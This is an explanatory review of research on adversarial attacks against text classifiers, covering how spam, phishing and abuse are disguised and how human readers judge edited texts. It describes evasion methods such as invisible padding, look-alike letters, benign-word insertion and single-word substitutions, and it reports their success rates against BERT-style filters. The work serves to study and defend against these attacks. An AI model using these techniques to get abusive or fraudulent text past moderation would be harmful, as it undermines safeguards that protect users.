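Phishing emails look quite different. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined 386 phishing emails that people had reported to a French anti-spam organisation in 2024. In 47%, the message was a picture of text, which leaves a text classifier almost nothing to read. In 31%, including some of the same emails, parts of the email were encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters that a simple filter may not decode. Only 4% broke up words with invisible formatting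 code, and one email used look-alike letters.

In 15% of the emails, the sender had added ordinary text, such as news articles or Wikipedia passages, and made it invisible on the screen. This is the old trick of adding good words to spam, except that the reader can't see them. A filter that reads the source code receives a heavily padded message while the recipient sees no edits, so the perturbation count depends on which version is measured.

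### The case against hidden edits

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that research on text attacks no longer reflects how real attackers work. Someone who posts abuse wants to get past the filter and be understood, and cares much less whether the edits are few, fluent or hard to notice. That person can see whether the post went through, but not the classifier's probabilities. They are unlikely to send hundreds of test queries for one post, and they usually know nothing about language processing. Chen and colleagues also found that most attack papers tested their methods on tasks such as sorting film reviews, which nobody has much reason to attack.

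They therefore assembled ten datasets of text that people do have a reason to disguise or slip past a check, and trained a BERT classifier on each. They also wrote a deliberately simple attack called ROCKET, which first adds harmless words to the start or end of the text, such as "peace" for toxic comments and "Reuters" for fake news. It then picks words at random and inserts a space or character, or deletes, swaps or replaces letters, until the label flips or it reaches a limit. ROCKET's rules came from real posts, practitioners' experience, earlier papers, competition reports and the researchers' intuition, so they are partly a guess about what attackers do.

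All the attacks in the comparison had access only to the classifier's final label. The table shows success rates for six of the datasets, with the average number of queries in brackets. The DeepWordBug results use the heavier of its two settings.

| Texts | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive tweets | 10.4% (78) | 56.8% (139) | 85.4% (22) | 72.4% (19) |
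| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 12.5% (202) | 40.4% (451) | 57.6% (46) | 64.2% (79) |
| Computer-generated reviews | 18.2% (360) | 94.6% (401) | 68.8% (75) | 97.2% (37) |
| Sensitive company emails | 23.9% (95) | 90.3% (141) | 79.9% (27) | 84.5% (21) |
| Satirical news | 2.9% (1,889) | 30.6% (5,102) | 1.9% (431) | 4.4% (324) |
| Enron spam | 0.1% (682) | 1.4% (2,955) | 0.0% (182) | 6.5% (57) |

BERT-Attack had the highest success rate on five of the ten datasets and ROCKET on four, but ROCKET always needed far fewer queries than BERT-Attack. Many of BERT-Attack's successes were also useless to an attacker because the edited text had lost its harmful meaning. Human annotators rated how well the edited texts kept that meaning, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (fully). On toxic comments, BERT-Attack often removed the insult itself and scored 0.35, compared with 1.03 for DeepWordBug and 1.98 for ROCKET.

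In the toxic-comment results, ROCKET's altered tweets were too long to post, since an ordinary tweet allows 280 characters. The attack added the word "peace" 180 times to tweets that averaged only 14 words. Those copies and their spaces account for 1,080 characters of the average edit distance of 1,083. The attack is extremely heavy by any count, but annotators had no trouble with the meaning because it left the abusive words almost untouched. A filter could also defeat the attack by deleting repeated words.

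The attacks also did poorly on spam, where attackers have some of the clearest motives. No method in the comparison changed the classifier's decision on more than 6.5% of the emails in either spam collection. The classifier was right on more than 99% of these emails before the attack, and a few odd characters rarely changed its decisions.

The five real posts that Chen and colleagues print, all in Chinese, have more modest edits than ROCKET's tweets. One post calls an author an idiot and a novel rubbish, with only one character changed in each insult. Another, an advertisement, has substituted characters in nearly every phrase. Five examples are too few to show what is typical, but real attacks evidently include both light and heavy edits.

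### The case for hiding them

The more common view is that attackers need to hide their edits. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) treats this as a requirement for any attack. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) explains that edits that create invalid words are unlikely to work against a real system because people and grammar checkers easily spot them.

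Part of the disagreement is about what "hidden" means. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes edits that preserve how a text looks from edits that preserve what it means. Chen and colleagues don't require the text to look the same, but they keep preserving its meaning as a top priority. Researchers still disagree about whether it hurts an attacker if someone notices the edits.

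Visible edits can hurt attackers when a moderator is watching. Le and colleagues argue that attackers who send messages in bulk need edits that pass for human writing, because a defender who recognises a trick can remove every message that uses it. Their tests support this. DeepWordBug flipped BERT's label on 56% of toxic comments, but only 4% once the defender converted look-alike characters back to normal letters. The attack that used human misspellings was not weakened, with 72% before and 76% after. Human misspellings are visible, but they survive because they follow no fixed rule.

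Visible edits also hurt the attacker when the victim has to trust the message. A phishing email that claims to come from a bank looks fake if its words are garbled, and in the emails that Dalmiere and colleagues studied, the tricks were mostly invisible to the reader. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news also work better when they read naturally. But someone who wants to insult a stranger or advertise a gambling site loses little if the reader notices odd spelling. Whether edits must be hidden therefore depends on the attacker's purpose, so applying a single rule to all text attacks is a mistake.

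Every attacker needs a text that readers can understand. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, express this as a trade-off. If U(d) is the share of readers who understand a text at edit level d, and D(d) is the probability that the detector flags it, the attacker's best level is the one that maximises

U(d) · (1 − D(d)).

Suppose that after one edit per message, 95% of readers can follow the text and the detector flags 70% of the messages. The attacker reaches 0.95 × 0.30, or about 29% of readers. If 80% can follow after three edits and the detector flags 30%, the reach rises to 56%. If 40% can follow after six edits and the detector flags 10%, the reach falls to 36%, so the attacker should stop at around three. A moderator who removes obviously disguised posts would further reduce the reach of heavily edited messages.

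To test the idea, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered between about 10% and 50% of the words by hand, in seven ways. They used language models as both detectors and readers. With code words, half of the sentences escaped detection after 1.7 to 3.7 replacements, depending on the model, but the models could no longer recover the original wording of half the sentences after only about one replacement. Altered spellings mostly stayed readable, but GPT-4o-mini still flagged over 80% of the sentences after five such changes.

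This probably understates how well code words work, because the models had to recover the exact original word, while a human reader only needs the gist. The code words were also new, whereas "unalive" works because millions of people have already learned it.

### The edits that nobody collects

Chen and colleagues base their argument on what real attackers do, and most of the evidence about that comes from disguises that somebody recognised. Collections of these disguises therefore leave out any edit that fooled the filter, the readers and the researchers.

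Collecting only reported messages can badly distort estimates of how heavily people edit. Suppose attackers send 500 lightly edited and 500 heavily edited messages, and recipients report 2% of the light ones and 40% of the heavy ones. The collection then contains 10 light and 200 heavy messages, so about 95% of the attacks in it are heavily edited, compared with half of those sent. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) studies text messages that customers of one mobile operator forwarded to a spam-reporting number, so it includes only messages that made someone suspicious.

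The search method also limits which edits researchers can find. Le and colleagues' program finds words that sound alike, so it would not detect that someone had written "simpleton" to avoid "moron". Even a person reading the comment could not tell without the original. Researchers can therefore count, at least roughly, the words people change by misspelling them, but not the words they replace with well-chosen synonyms.

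Other biases have the opposite effect. Dalmiere and colleagues note that people who compile email datasets often throw out corrupted or abnormal messages, which removes many of the most heavily disguised ones. Old tricks also stop working as filters improve. Ye and colleagues give the example of "mo.ron", which had cut a comment's Perspective toxicity score from 0.80 to 0.13 in an earlier study. In 2022 the same comment scored 0.86.

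Ke, Li and Vorobeychik paid people to edit spam and recorded their edits whether or not anyone would have noticed them, so the experiment largely avoids the selection problem. The participants preferred altering letters to using synonyms, which supports Chen and colleagues' view of what ordinary people do, but they had no program to suggest synonyms.

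## How heavily a text can be edited before readers notice or its meaning changes

The number of changed words is a poor measure of whether an edited text is still valid, meaning that a human reader would find its meaning and correct label unchanged. The invented restaurant review below and two edited versions of it illustrate this.

| Version | Words changed | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| "After a meal like that, I would gladly bring my friends to this restaurant again." | None | Positive |
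| "After a dinner like that, I would happily take my pals to this place again." | 5 of 15 (33%) | Positive |
| "After a meal like that, I would never bring my friends to this restaurant again." | 1 of 15 (7%) | Negative |

If a classifier labels both edited versions negative, it is wrong about the heavily edited one and right about the one with a single changed word. An attack program that checks only whether the label flipped would count both as successes, and the invalid one would look more impressive because it changed only one word.

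Real attacks also produce such borderline cases. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes a review that calls a film watchable "yet hardly memorable". When TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", BERT's prediction changed from 83.9% negative to 99.8% positive. It is debatable how much of a mistake the new prediction was.

### Readers' verdicts on synonym attacks

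Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and the genetic attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). Small reader studies published with each attack had found the edited texts similar to the originals. For each combination of attack and dataset, Morris and colleagues showed each of 100 successful examples to ten online workers, next to the original and with the differences highlighted. The workers rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree").

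Jin and colleagues had reported a much better result for TextFooler. Their judges rated each edited text as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0) to the original, and the average on short film reviews was 0.91. Morris and colleagues attribute the high score to the question the judges were asked, because people tend to call two passages similar when most of the words match, even if the few that differ change the meaning. This probably explains most of the difference, although the two teams also attacked different classifiers.

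The paper's best-known figure, that 38% of the edits introduced grammatical errors, came from an automatic checker called LanguageTool rather than from readers. Readers judged whether short film reviews were real or computer-altered. They answered "altered" in 57% of judgements of edited reviews and 19% of judgements of real ones, so they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

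Morris and colleagues then looked for similarity thresholds at which readers would accept the edits. TextFooler requires a similarity of at least 0.5, out of a maximum of 1, between the vectors of a word and its substitute. Morris and colleagues raised this minimum to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the original and edited passages, and rejected any edit that added a grammatical error.

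| Texts | Attack success: original limits | Attack success: stricter limits | Meaning score: original limits | Meaning score: stricter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

The stricter attack also changed fewer words, although it had no limit on how many it could change. On short film reviews, its successful attacks changed 11.1% of the words, compared with 18.9% for the looser attack, or about two words instead of four in a review of average length. Most of the fall in success came from the limit on individual words. Removing that limit raised the success rate on the short reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%.

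### Multiplying bad substitutions

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, object that such strict limits also reject many substitutions that readers accept, so some of the lost attacks were valid. Yet they judge the attacks even more harshly. Ten workers rated 100 substitutions from each of four attacks, shown with a few words of context, on a seven-point scale for whether the change preserved the meaning. A substitution counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5, "somewhat agree". About 24% of TextFooler's substitutions counted as valid, compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE, another attack that uses BERT to propose new words.

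To get from single words to whole texts, they counted a text as valid only if every substitution in it was valid, and treated the substitutions as independent:

P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) · vⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words and v is the share of valid substitutions. With v = 0.24, an attack that changes one word is valid 24% of the time, one that changes two words 5.8%, and one that changes five words 0.08%. Averaged over the attacks' actual word counts, about 4% of TextFooler's successes come out as valid and about 1% of BAE's. This is the source of the paper's headline claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

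Heavy edits inevitably do badly under this formula because each additional edited word multiplies the estimate by 0.24. No reader in the study judged a whole edited text. A reader might well reject "pals" as a substitute for "friends" in the restaurant review and still be sure that the review is positive. The 96% to 99% figure is therefore an estimate based on a very strict standard of meaning, and it is weak evidence of how often the label is wrong.

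Hauser and colleagues also found a loophole in TextFooler that helped only attacks that changed several words. Its sentence check compared each new version with the previous one, not the original, so small changes could add up to a large one over ten steps. When they made the check compare with the original, at the same threshold, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

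### Whether more changed words do more damage

The largest reader study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), surveyed 378 adults about nine word-substitution attacks on film and service reviews of up to 50 words. The participants labelled each review as positive or negative, said whether they thought a computer had altered it, and rated how clear its meaning was.

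| | Unedited reviews | Edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Participants gave the original label | 88.8% | 71.9% |
| Participants thought a computer had altered the text | 21.4% | 60.3% |
| Clarity of meaning, from 1 to 4 | 3.44 | 2.60 |

Participants gave the original label to 55.4% of BAE's texts, little better than chance, and to 85.9% of TextFooler's, close to the figure for unedited reviews. Hauser and colleagues had put TextFooler's valid share at about 4%. The two teams used different texts, but most of the gap must come from the different questions they asked, since a review can keep its sentiment despite several clumsy synonyms.

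Dyrmishi and colleagues also grouped the edited texts by perturbation rate, in steps of 5 percentage points up to 40%. In a 50-word review, this means anywhere from one or two changed words to about 20. As the rate rose, participants became more suspicious, found the text less clear and thought it kept less of the original meaning. But they were no less likely to give it the original label, and no better at picking out the changed words. When they knew how many words had changed, they found about half of them.

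Surprisingly, the survey found no link between heavy editing and wrong labels. It could have missed a moderate effect, because the lightest group had only 120 judgements, against 452 in the heaviest. On the other hand, two of the four attacks that kept the label best never changed more than 20% of the words. Their absence from the heavier groups should have made heavy edits look worse, but it apparently didn't.

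Smaller studies suggest the same. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) compared weaker and stronger versions of three attacks, using 50 edited reviews for each version. The stronger versions of TextFooler and HotFlip (which uses the classifier's internals to choose its swaps) were allowed to change more words. Raters agreed with the original sentiment slightly more often for these versions than for the weaker ones.

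One likely reason is that light attacks succeed by changing the word that carries the sentiment. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 people to replace words in 170 film reviews to make a classifier mislabel them, then asked other people to judge the sentiment of the results. Raters saw the original sentiment in 90% of the edited reviews that failed to fool the classifier but only 58% of those that succeeded. The same figures were 98% and 86% for the genetic attack, and 97% and 82% for BAE. Edits that fool the classifier more often change the meaning too, so any collection of successful attacks contains an unusual number of damaged texts, including lightly edited ones.

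### Changed names

Some word changes do more harm than others. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, ran TextFooler on Trustpilot customer reviews and on film reviews. They showed readers pairs of original and edited texts, 1,800 from Trustpilot and 603 from the film reviews, with the changed words in colour. Readers rated the pairs from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different), and the average was 2.82 for Trustpilot and 2.94 for film reviews. They rated only about 10% of the edited Trustpilot reviews "very close" to the original.

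Edits that changed names got the worst score, 3.12. In one review, the attack turned "china", meaning the country, into "porcelain". Tonni and colleagues then barred the attack from changing names, using word forms that didn't fit or introducing foreign words, and reran it on the 449 Trustpilot reviews that readers had given the worst ratings, 4 or 5. Readers judged 247 of the new versions closer to the original than the first altered versions. Part of that gain would have appeared by chance, because most pairs had a single judge and only the worst-rated reviews were rated again.

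### Rewriting by language models

All of these attacks replace words one at a time and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged, which is why the results so often read badly. A language model can rewrite the whole text. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), people and the language model Llama 3.3 both attacked a classifier built to tell true personal stories from invented ones. They had up to ten attempts per story, saw the classifier's prediction and confidence after each, and had to keep the meaning and roughly the same length.

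Another 349 people rated whether each rewritten story followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original. The model's rewrites were rated as highly as the unedited stories. The human rewrites scored lower, and the researchers excluded the 70 lowest-rated of 293. Yet the model had changed the stories more than the human writers had on most of the 30 language features the researchers measured.

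| Goal | Success: people | Success: Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make an invented story pass as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true story pass as invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |

The lopsided result suggests that the model had learned little about what lies look like and that this classifier happens to rate the model's ordinary style as truthful. When Pfründer and colleagues asked the model only to paraphrase, without mentioning lies or a classifier, 35.4% of the invented stories passed as true after one rewrite, compared with 53.8% after the first attempt with the attack instructions. So a very heavy edit can fool a classifier without any queries to it or any intent to attack, and still make sense to readers.

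The check on meaning was loose, though. In the one example the researchers print in full, the original writer picks up a niece "around 9am" and the model's version leaves this out. A question about a three-sentence summary would not catch this omission. *Q-FAKER* (2025), which also uses a language model to write its attacks, reports good ratings for label, meaning and naturalness, but from only four evaluators.

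Some researchers now also use a language model as the judge. *LBA* (2026) had GPT-4o label short film reviews. GPT-4o labeled 91.5% of the unedited reviews correctly, but apparently agreed with the original label on only 61% to 66% of the edited ones, depending on the attack. A third of the edits may have changed the sentiment, or the edits may have fooled GPT-4o, and there is no way to tell without human readers.

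### Mislabelled test data

Researchers usually assume that an edited text keeps its original label without checking with readers, so some of a classifier's measured errors may not be errors. Suppose an attack flips the classifier's answer on 80 of 100 correctly classified reviews. If readers still give the original label to 72% of those 80, as in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, the classifier is clearly wrong on about 58 and may be right on the other 22. Participants also disagreed with the label of 11% of the unedited reviews. Adjusting for that raises the share of edited texts that keep their label to 81% (72 divided by 89), and the attack's real success rate would be about 65% instead of 80%.

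For sentiment in short reviews, the survey gives no reason to correct more for heavy attacks than for light ones. But readers thought heavier edits preserved less of the meaning, so tasks that depend on finer details may well need a larger correction as attackers change more words.

Wrong labels can also harm training. When Morris and colleagues added 7,382 of TextFooler's edited reviews to a classifier's training data, its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell slightly. Adding 825 reviews from the stricter attack raised it slightly. Mislabelled examples would explain the difference, but the comparison can't prove it because the first set was nine times the size of the second.

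An attack detector, by contrast, is right to flag an edited review even if the sentiment has changed. But a test full of garbled sentences can make edits too easy to detect, so the detector scores higher than it would against fluent rewrites.

### Texts that stay harmful

Heavy attacks still matter, because an edit can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. Film reviews are unusual in that their label often depends on one or two words. If a scammer changes "your parcel is waiting, pay the fee here" to "your tax refund is waiting, pay the fee here", the meaning is different but the message is still fraud. In Pfründer and colleagues' experiment, a story's label depends on whether the events happened to the writer, so rewording cannot change it.

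Abuse lies somewhere in between. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes an attempt to use GPT-4o mini to remove the toxicity from posts while keeping their meaning. This failed for some posts, as it had for human annotators on an earlier project, because any rewording that kept the message kept the abuse. Other posts become harmless when the insult is removed. This happened to many of the toxic comments that BERT-Attack edited in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and a classifier that lets those comments through is correct.

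Readers' suspicion does not rule out heavy attacks either, because it hurts only some attackers. Participants in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues still took about 40% of the edited reviews for human writing. That rate would be poor for someone forging a letter to a single victim, but it could be enough for someone sending messages in bulk.

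## Accuracy of classifiers as more words are changed

Most attack programs stop as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer, so to measure how accuracy falls as editing gets heavier, an experimenter has to fix the amount of editing and test accuracy at each level. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes RobTest, a toolkit for this.

### Eight kinds of edit at fixed levels

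RobTest makes eight kinds of edit and measures how heavy each one is on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues call this measure the perturbation degree. The example sentences below are invented.

| Edit | What "The film is smart and playful" might turn into | What the degree measures |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | The flim is smrt and playful | Characters or words changed |
| Look-alike letters | The fílm is smàrt and playful | Characters or words changed |
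| Sound-alike spelling | The philm is smart and playfull | Characters or words changed |
| Synonyms | The movie is clever and playful | Words changed |
| Words that fit the context | The script is smart and playful | Words changed |
| Other word forms | The films were smart and playful | Words changed |
| New sentence structure | What a smart and playful film it is | Distance between sentence vectors |
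| Irrelevant addition | The film is smart and playful. Two is not three. | Distance between sentence vectors |

Each of the three spelling edits has two versions. One imitates an attacker, who may change several characters in a word, and its degree is the share of characters changed. The other imitates an ordinary user and changes one character per word, so its degree is the share of words changed. Counting both versions, there are eleven tests. A degree of 0.3 does not mean the same thing in every test, so the results only show how accuracy falls within each test.

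Chen and colleagues tested two sizes of RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, on short film reviews from SST-2, AG News items and toxic comments. They took 1,000 texts from each collection and made at least 100 edited variants of each text at every degree of editing. RobTest can edit without any information from the classifier, or it can mask each word in turn and edit only the words whose masking lowers the classifier's confidence most.

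They then computed two kinds of accuracy. Average accuracy is the share of variants that the classifier gets right, averaged over all the texts. Worst-case accuracy is the share of texts for which the classifier gets every variant right. The table shows both for the smaller model, RoBERTa-base, on film reviews with typos added by an attacker.

| Share of characters changed | Typos anywhere: average | Typos anywhere: worst case | Important words only: average | Important words only: worst case |
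|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 0.05 | 90.1% | 35.5% | 71.7% | 66.3% |
| 0.1 | 84.5% | 13.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| 0.2 | 73.5% | 2.1% | 54.6% | 29.7% |
| 0.3 | 65.5% | 0.4% | 53.9% | 18.8% |
| 0.4 | 60.6% | 0.2% | 51.5% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 56.9% | 0.1% | 48.9% | 7.3% |
| 0.6 | 54.4% | 0.1% | 48.0% | 5.8% |

Even the lightest level can put typos in many of a review's words. A 20-word review has roughly 110 characters, so a degree of 0.05 alters five or six of them. If each falls in a different word, at least a quarter of the words have a typo.

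### One try or a hundred

At a degree of 0.05, the classifier labels about 90.1% of the variants correctly, but it gets every variant right for only 35.5% of the reviews. This worst-case figure is so much lower because the attacker gets at least 100 tries at each review and needs only one to succeed.

The classifier got 95.3% of the unedited reviews right, so a random variant of one of these has roughly a 94.5% chance of also being classified correctly (90.1 divided by 95.3). If all these reviews were equally fragile and every variant were an independent try, the classifier would get all 100 variants right for about 0.4% of the reviews (0.945¹⁰⁰). It did so for about 37%, and it got about 9% of the variants of the other reviews wrong. Some reviews are much easier to attack than others, which an average over all the variants doesn't show.

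In the same table, an attacker flips more reviews by trying 100 lightly edited variants than by making one heavily edited attempt. One random attempt at a degree of 0.05 flips about 5% of the correctly classified reviews, and trying 100 variants at that degree raises this to about 63%. A single attempt at a degree of 0.6, which changes most of the characters in the text, flips about 43%.

When attackers change many words, neither measure is much use for judging a classifier. Average accuracy levels off near 50% because guessing between two categories is right half the time. A classifier that is close to guessing has almost no chance of getting all 100 variants right, so worst-case accuracy is near zero for almost any classifier. Chen and colleagues point out that this makes models hard to compare, so they report the average.

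Editing only the important words lowers average accuracy much faster than making typos anywhere, from 95.3% to 71.7% at the first step. But worst-case accuracy is higher, at 66.3% compared with 35.5% for typos anywhere. Chen and colleagues think this is because edits to the same few words produce less varied attempts. The important words are therefore the better target for an attacker with one try, though an attacker with a hundred tries would benefit from editing other words too.

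RoBERTa-large, the bigger model, did better against light typos, with a worst-case accuracy of 42.9% at a degree of 0.05. At a degree of 0.2, both models had a worst-case accuracy of 2.1%.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the kind of edit, and a classifier that copes with many changes of one kind may fail after a few of another. Across the eleven tests on film reviews, with edits made without information from the classifier, RoBERTa-base's worst-case accuracy ranged from 23.4% to 90.2% at a degree of 0.05 and from 0% to 83.4% at 0.6.

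### How many of the failures count

Chen and colleagues estimated how many of the classifier's wrong answers were real mistakes by showing three annotators 50 successful adversarial examples for each kind of edit at each of five degrees. The annotators saw the original text and its label, and marked an edited text valid only if the label still held and the part of the text that determines the label kept its meaning. The table gives the share that a majority marked valid, using the attacker's version of the three spelling edits.

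| Edit | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 96% | 94% | 26% | 6% | 2% |
| Look-alike letters | 100% | 98% | 94% | 86% | 70% |
| Sound-alike spelling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Synonyms | 44% | 32% | 20% | 14% | 14% |
| Words that fit the context | 46% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 6% |
| Other word forms | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| New sentence structure | – | 28% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
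| Irrelevant addition | 98% | 94% | 94% | 82% | 64% |

Typos at a degree of 0.05 lower worst-case accuracy by about 60 points, and 96% of the successful examples were rated valid, which confirms the damage. At 0.3 only about a quarter were rated valid, so most of the remaining fall comes from texts that people would also struggle with. Results at low degrees are the more useful guide to what typos can do, because an attacker who may change 30% of the characters can also choose to change only 5%.

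Synonyms look much worse, with fewer than half of the successful examples valid even at the lightest level of editing. This agrees with other studies, in which readers judged TextFooler's and BERT-Attack's substitutions harshly. Validity falls steadily here as editing gets heavier, whereas in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey heavier editing did not make readers more likely to mislabel a review. The standard is stricter here because an example must keep its meaning as well as its label. For sound-alike spellings and other word forms, heavier editing made almost no difference.

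Chen and colleagues want the final score for each kind of edit to give less weight to the levels where fewer texts are valid. They take the accuracies θ₁, θ₂, … in order from the highest degree to the lowest, start with V₁ = θ₁, and update the score with

V_t = β · V_(t−1) + (1 − β) · θ_t.

They set β to 0.5. For worst-case accuracy with typos anywhere, the calculation starts at 0.1 for a degree of 0.6 and runs as follows:

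- Degree 0.5: half of 0.1 plus half of 0.1 gives 0.1.
- Degree 0.4: half of 0.1 plus half of 0.2 gives 0.15.
- Degree 0.3: half of 0.15 plus half of 0.4 gives 0.275.
- Degree 0.2: half of 0.275 plus half of 2.1 gives 1.19.
- Degree 0.1: half of 1.19 plus half of 13.5 gives 7.34.
- Degree 0.05: half of 7.34 plus half of 35.5 gives 21.4, the published score.

The calculation leaves out unedited texts and gives half of the total weight to the lightest level of editing, 0.05. A classifier with 40% accuracy at that level and 0% at all others would score 20, the same as one with 20% accuracy at every level.

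The score depends heavily on β. The same accuracies give 33.2 with β at 0.1 and 5.0 with β at 0.9, because a larger β gives more weight to the earlier, heavily edited levels. Chen and colleagues state the reverse, recommending a smaller β for high-stakes uses to emphasise heavy edits. With this formula, following that advice would produce a higher score that mostly reflected light edits.

### Changing a single word

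In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) counted how often existing attacks fooled a BERT classifier by changing only one word. On film reviews, one change was enough in 49% of TextFooler's successes and 66% of those of CLARE, which uses a language model to replace, insert or merge words. On the somewhat longer AG News items, the figures were 17% and 39%.

They then measured how much damage each word in BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 can do. A word's flip capability, κ, is the share of correctly classified texts that the word can flip when it replaces some other word. The classifier's robustness to single-word changes, ρ, is the share of text-word pairs for which no position works, so

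ρ = 1 − (average κ over the vocabulary).

On AG News, ρ was 90.9%, which means that for the average news item, about 9% of the vocabulary, or some 2,700 words, would change the classifier's answer if put in the right place. The most damaging 0.1% of words could each flip at least 38.7% of the news items and 49.4% of the film reviews. Many of these flips are not real mistakes, because κ, the share of texts a word can flip, includes cases where the word changes the text's meaning. Computing these figures exactly took 197 hours on a graphics processor for AG News and 115 for the film reviews.

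Xu and colleagues' attack, SP-Attack, generates candidates by putting each of the 50 words with the highest estimated κ in every position of the text, so a 43-word news item gives 2,150 candidates. The program tests them in random order until it finds 50 that change the classifier's answer or has tested them all, then picks the best by fluency and similarity to the original. Estimating κ requires access to the classifier's internals, so Xu and colleagues imagine an insider leaking a list of useful words to attackers who lack that access.

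SP-Attack flipped the classifier's prediction on 82.7% of the AG News items and 93.5% of the film reviews. TextFooler, which may change many words, did so on 65.2% and 72.4%. Human annotators judged that 87% of the news items and 93% of the reviews edited by SP-Attack kept their label, compared with 80% and 69% for TextFooler.

To defend against this, Xu and colleagues trained the classifier further on texts with one changed word. In half of each training batch, a program replaced the word that seemed most likely to cause an error. The rest were original texts, texts with a random replacement, and texts with an added word typical of another category.

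| Texts | SP-Attack success on BERT: before | SP-Attack success on BERT: after | Accuracy on unedited texts: before | Accuracy on unedited texts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 82.7% | 33.7% | 93.7% | 94.3% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 93.5% | 61.8% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 82.1% | 68.8% | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Hate speech | 92.1% | 64.4% | 94.5% | 93.7% |

The defence reduces accuracy only slightly, but a one-word attack still works on most texts outside AG News. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the defence did not help for the first set of film reviews, where the attack's success rate went from 73.2% to 73.4%.

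After the defence, Xu and colleagues measured a ρ of 99.8% for BERT on that set's training reviews but only 83.1% on its test reviews, so much of the improvement did not carry over to new reviews. Attacks can still have a high success rate when ρ is high, because ρ averages over all words and the attacker needs only one that works. RobTest's average and worst case differ for the same reason.

Training on one-word edits also made TextFooler, CLARE and BAE, which may change several words, less successful in 20 of 24 comparisons. This is the closest thing to evidence that training on the lightest edits protects against heavier ones, but Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the edited text stays above a fixed similarity to the original. If the defence forces an attack to change more words, some edits that still fool the classifier will drop below that limit and count as failures,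 even though a spammer who doesn't mind clumsy wording could still use them.

### Training on heavily edited texts

In a small experiment in the TextFooler paper, Jin and colleagues added texts that TextFooler had successfully altered to a classifier's training data, retrained the classifier, and attacked it again. Its accuracy under attack rose, and so did the share of words the attack had to change.

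In *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) attacked the classifier throughout its training. Existing attacks were too slow for this, so the team used Geometry Attack, a faster one that uses the classifier's internals to choose replacement words. It could replace up to 40% of a text's words, within a separate limit on the number of replacements. The researchers then tested the trained classifier against attacks that were not used in training.

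| Texts and attack | Success: ordinary BERT | Success: trained BERT | Words replaced: ordinary BERT | Words replaced: trained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler | 87.6% | 25.1% | 25.7% | 29.3% |
| AG News, PWWS | 63.6% | 26.1% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| AG News, BAE | 17.9% | 10.7% | 7.4% | 7.7% |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 99.0% | 75.3% | 6.5% | 12.7% |
| IMDB, PWWS | 99.2% | 79.1% | 4.3% | 9.3% |
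| IMDB, BAE | 54.0% | 35.1% | 3.0% | 3.6% |

With this kind of training, all four attacks replaced a larger share of words on all four datasets that Meng and colleagues used. In an IMDB review of average length (292 words here), TextFooler replaced about 37 words, up from about 19, and still succeeded three times out of four. The training therefore stops some attacks but makes many of the others change more words. If a defender also runs an attack detector, the attacks that reach it will have more words changed than those in most published test sets.

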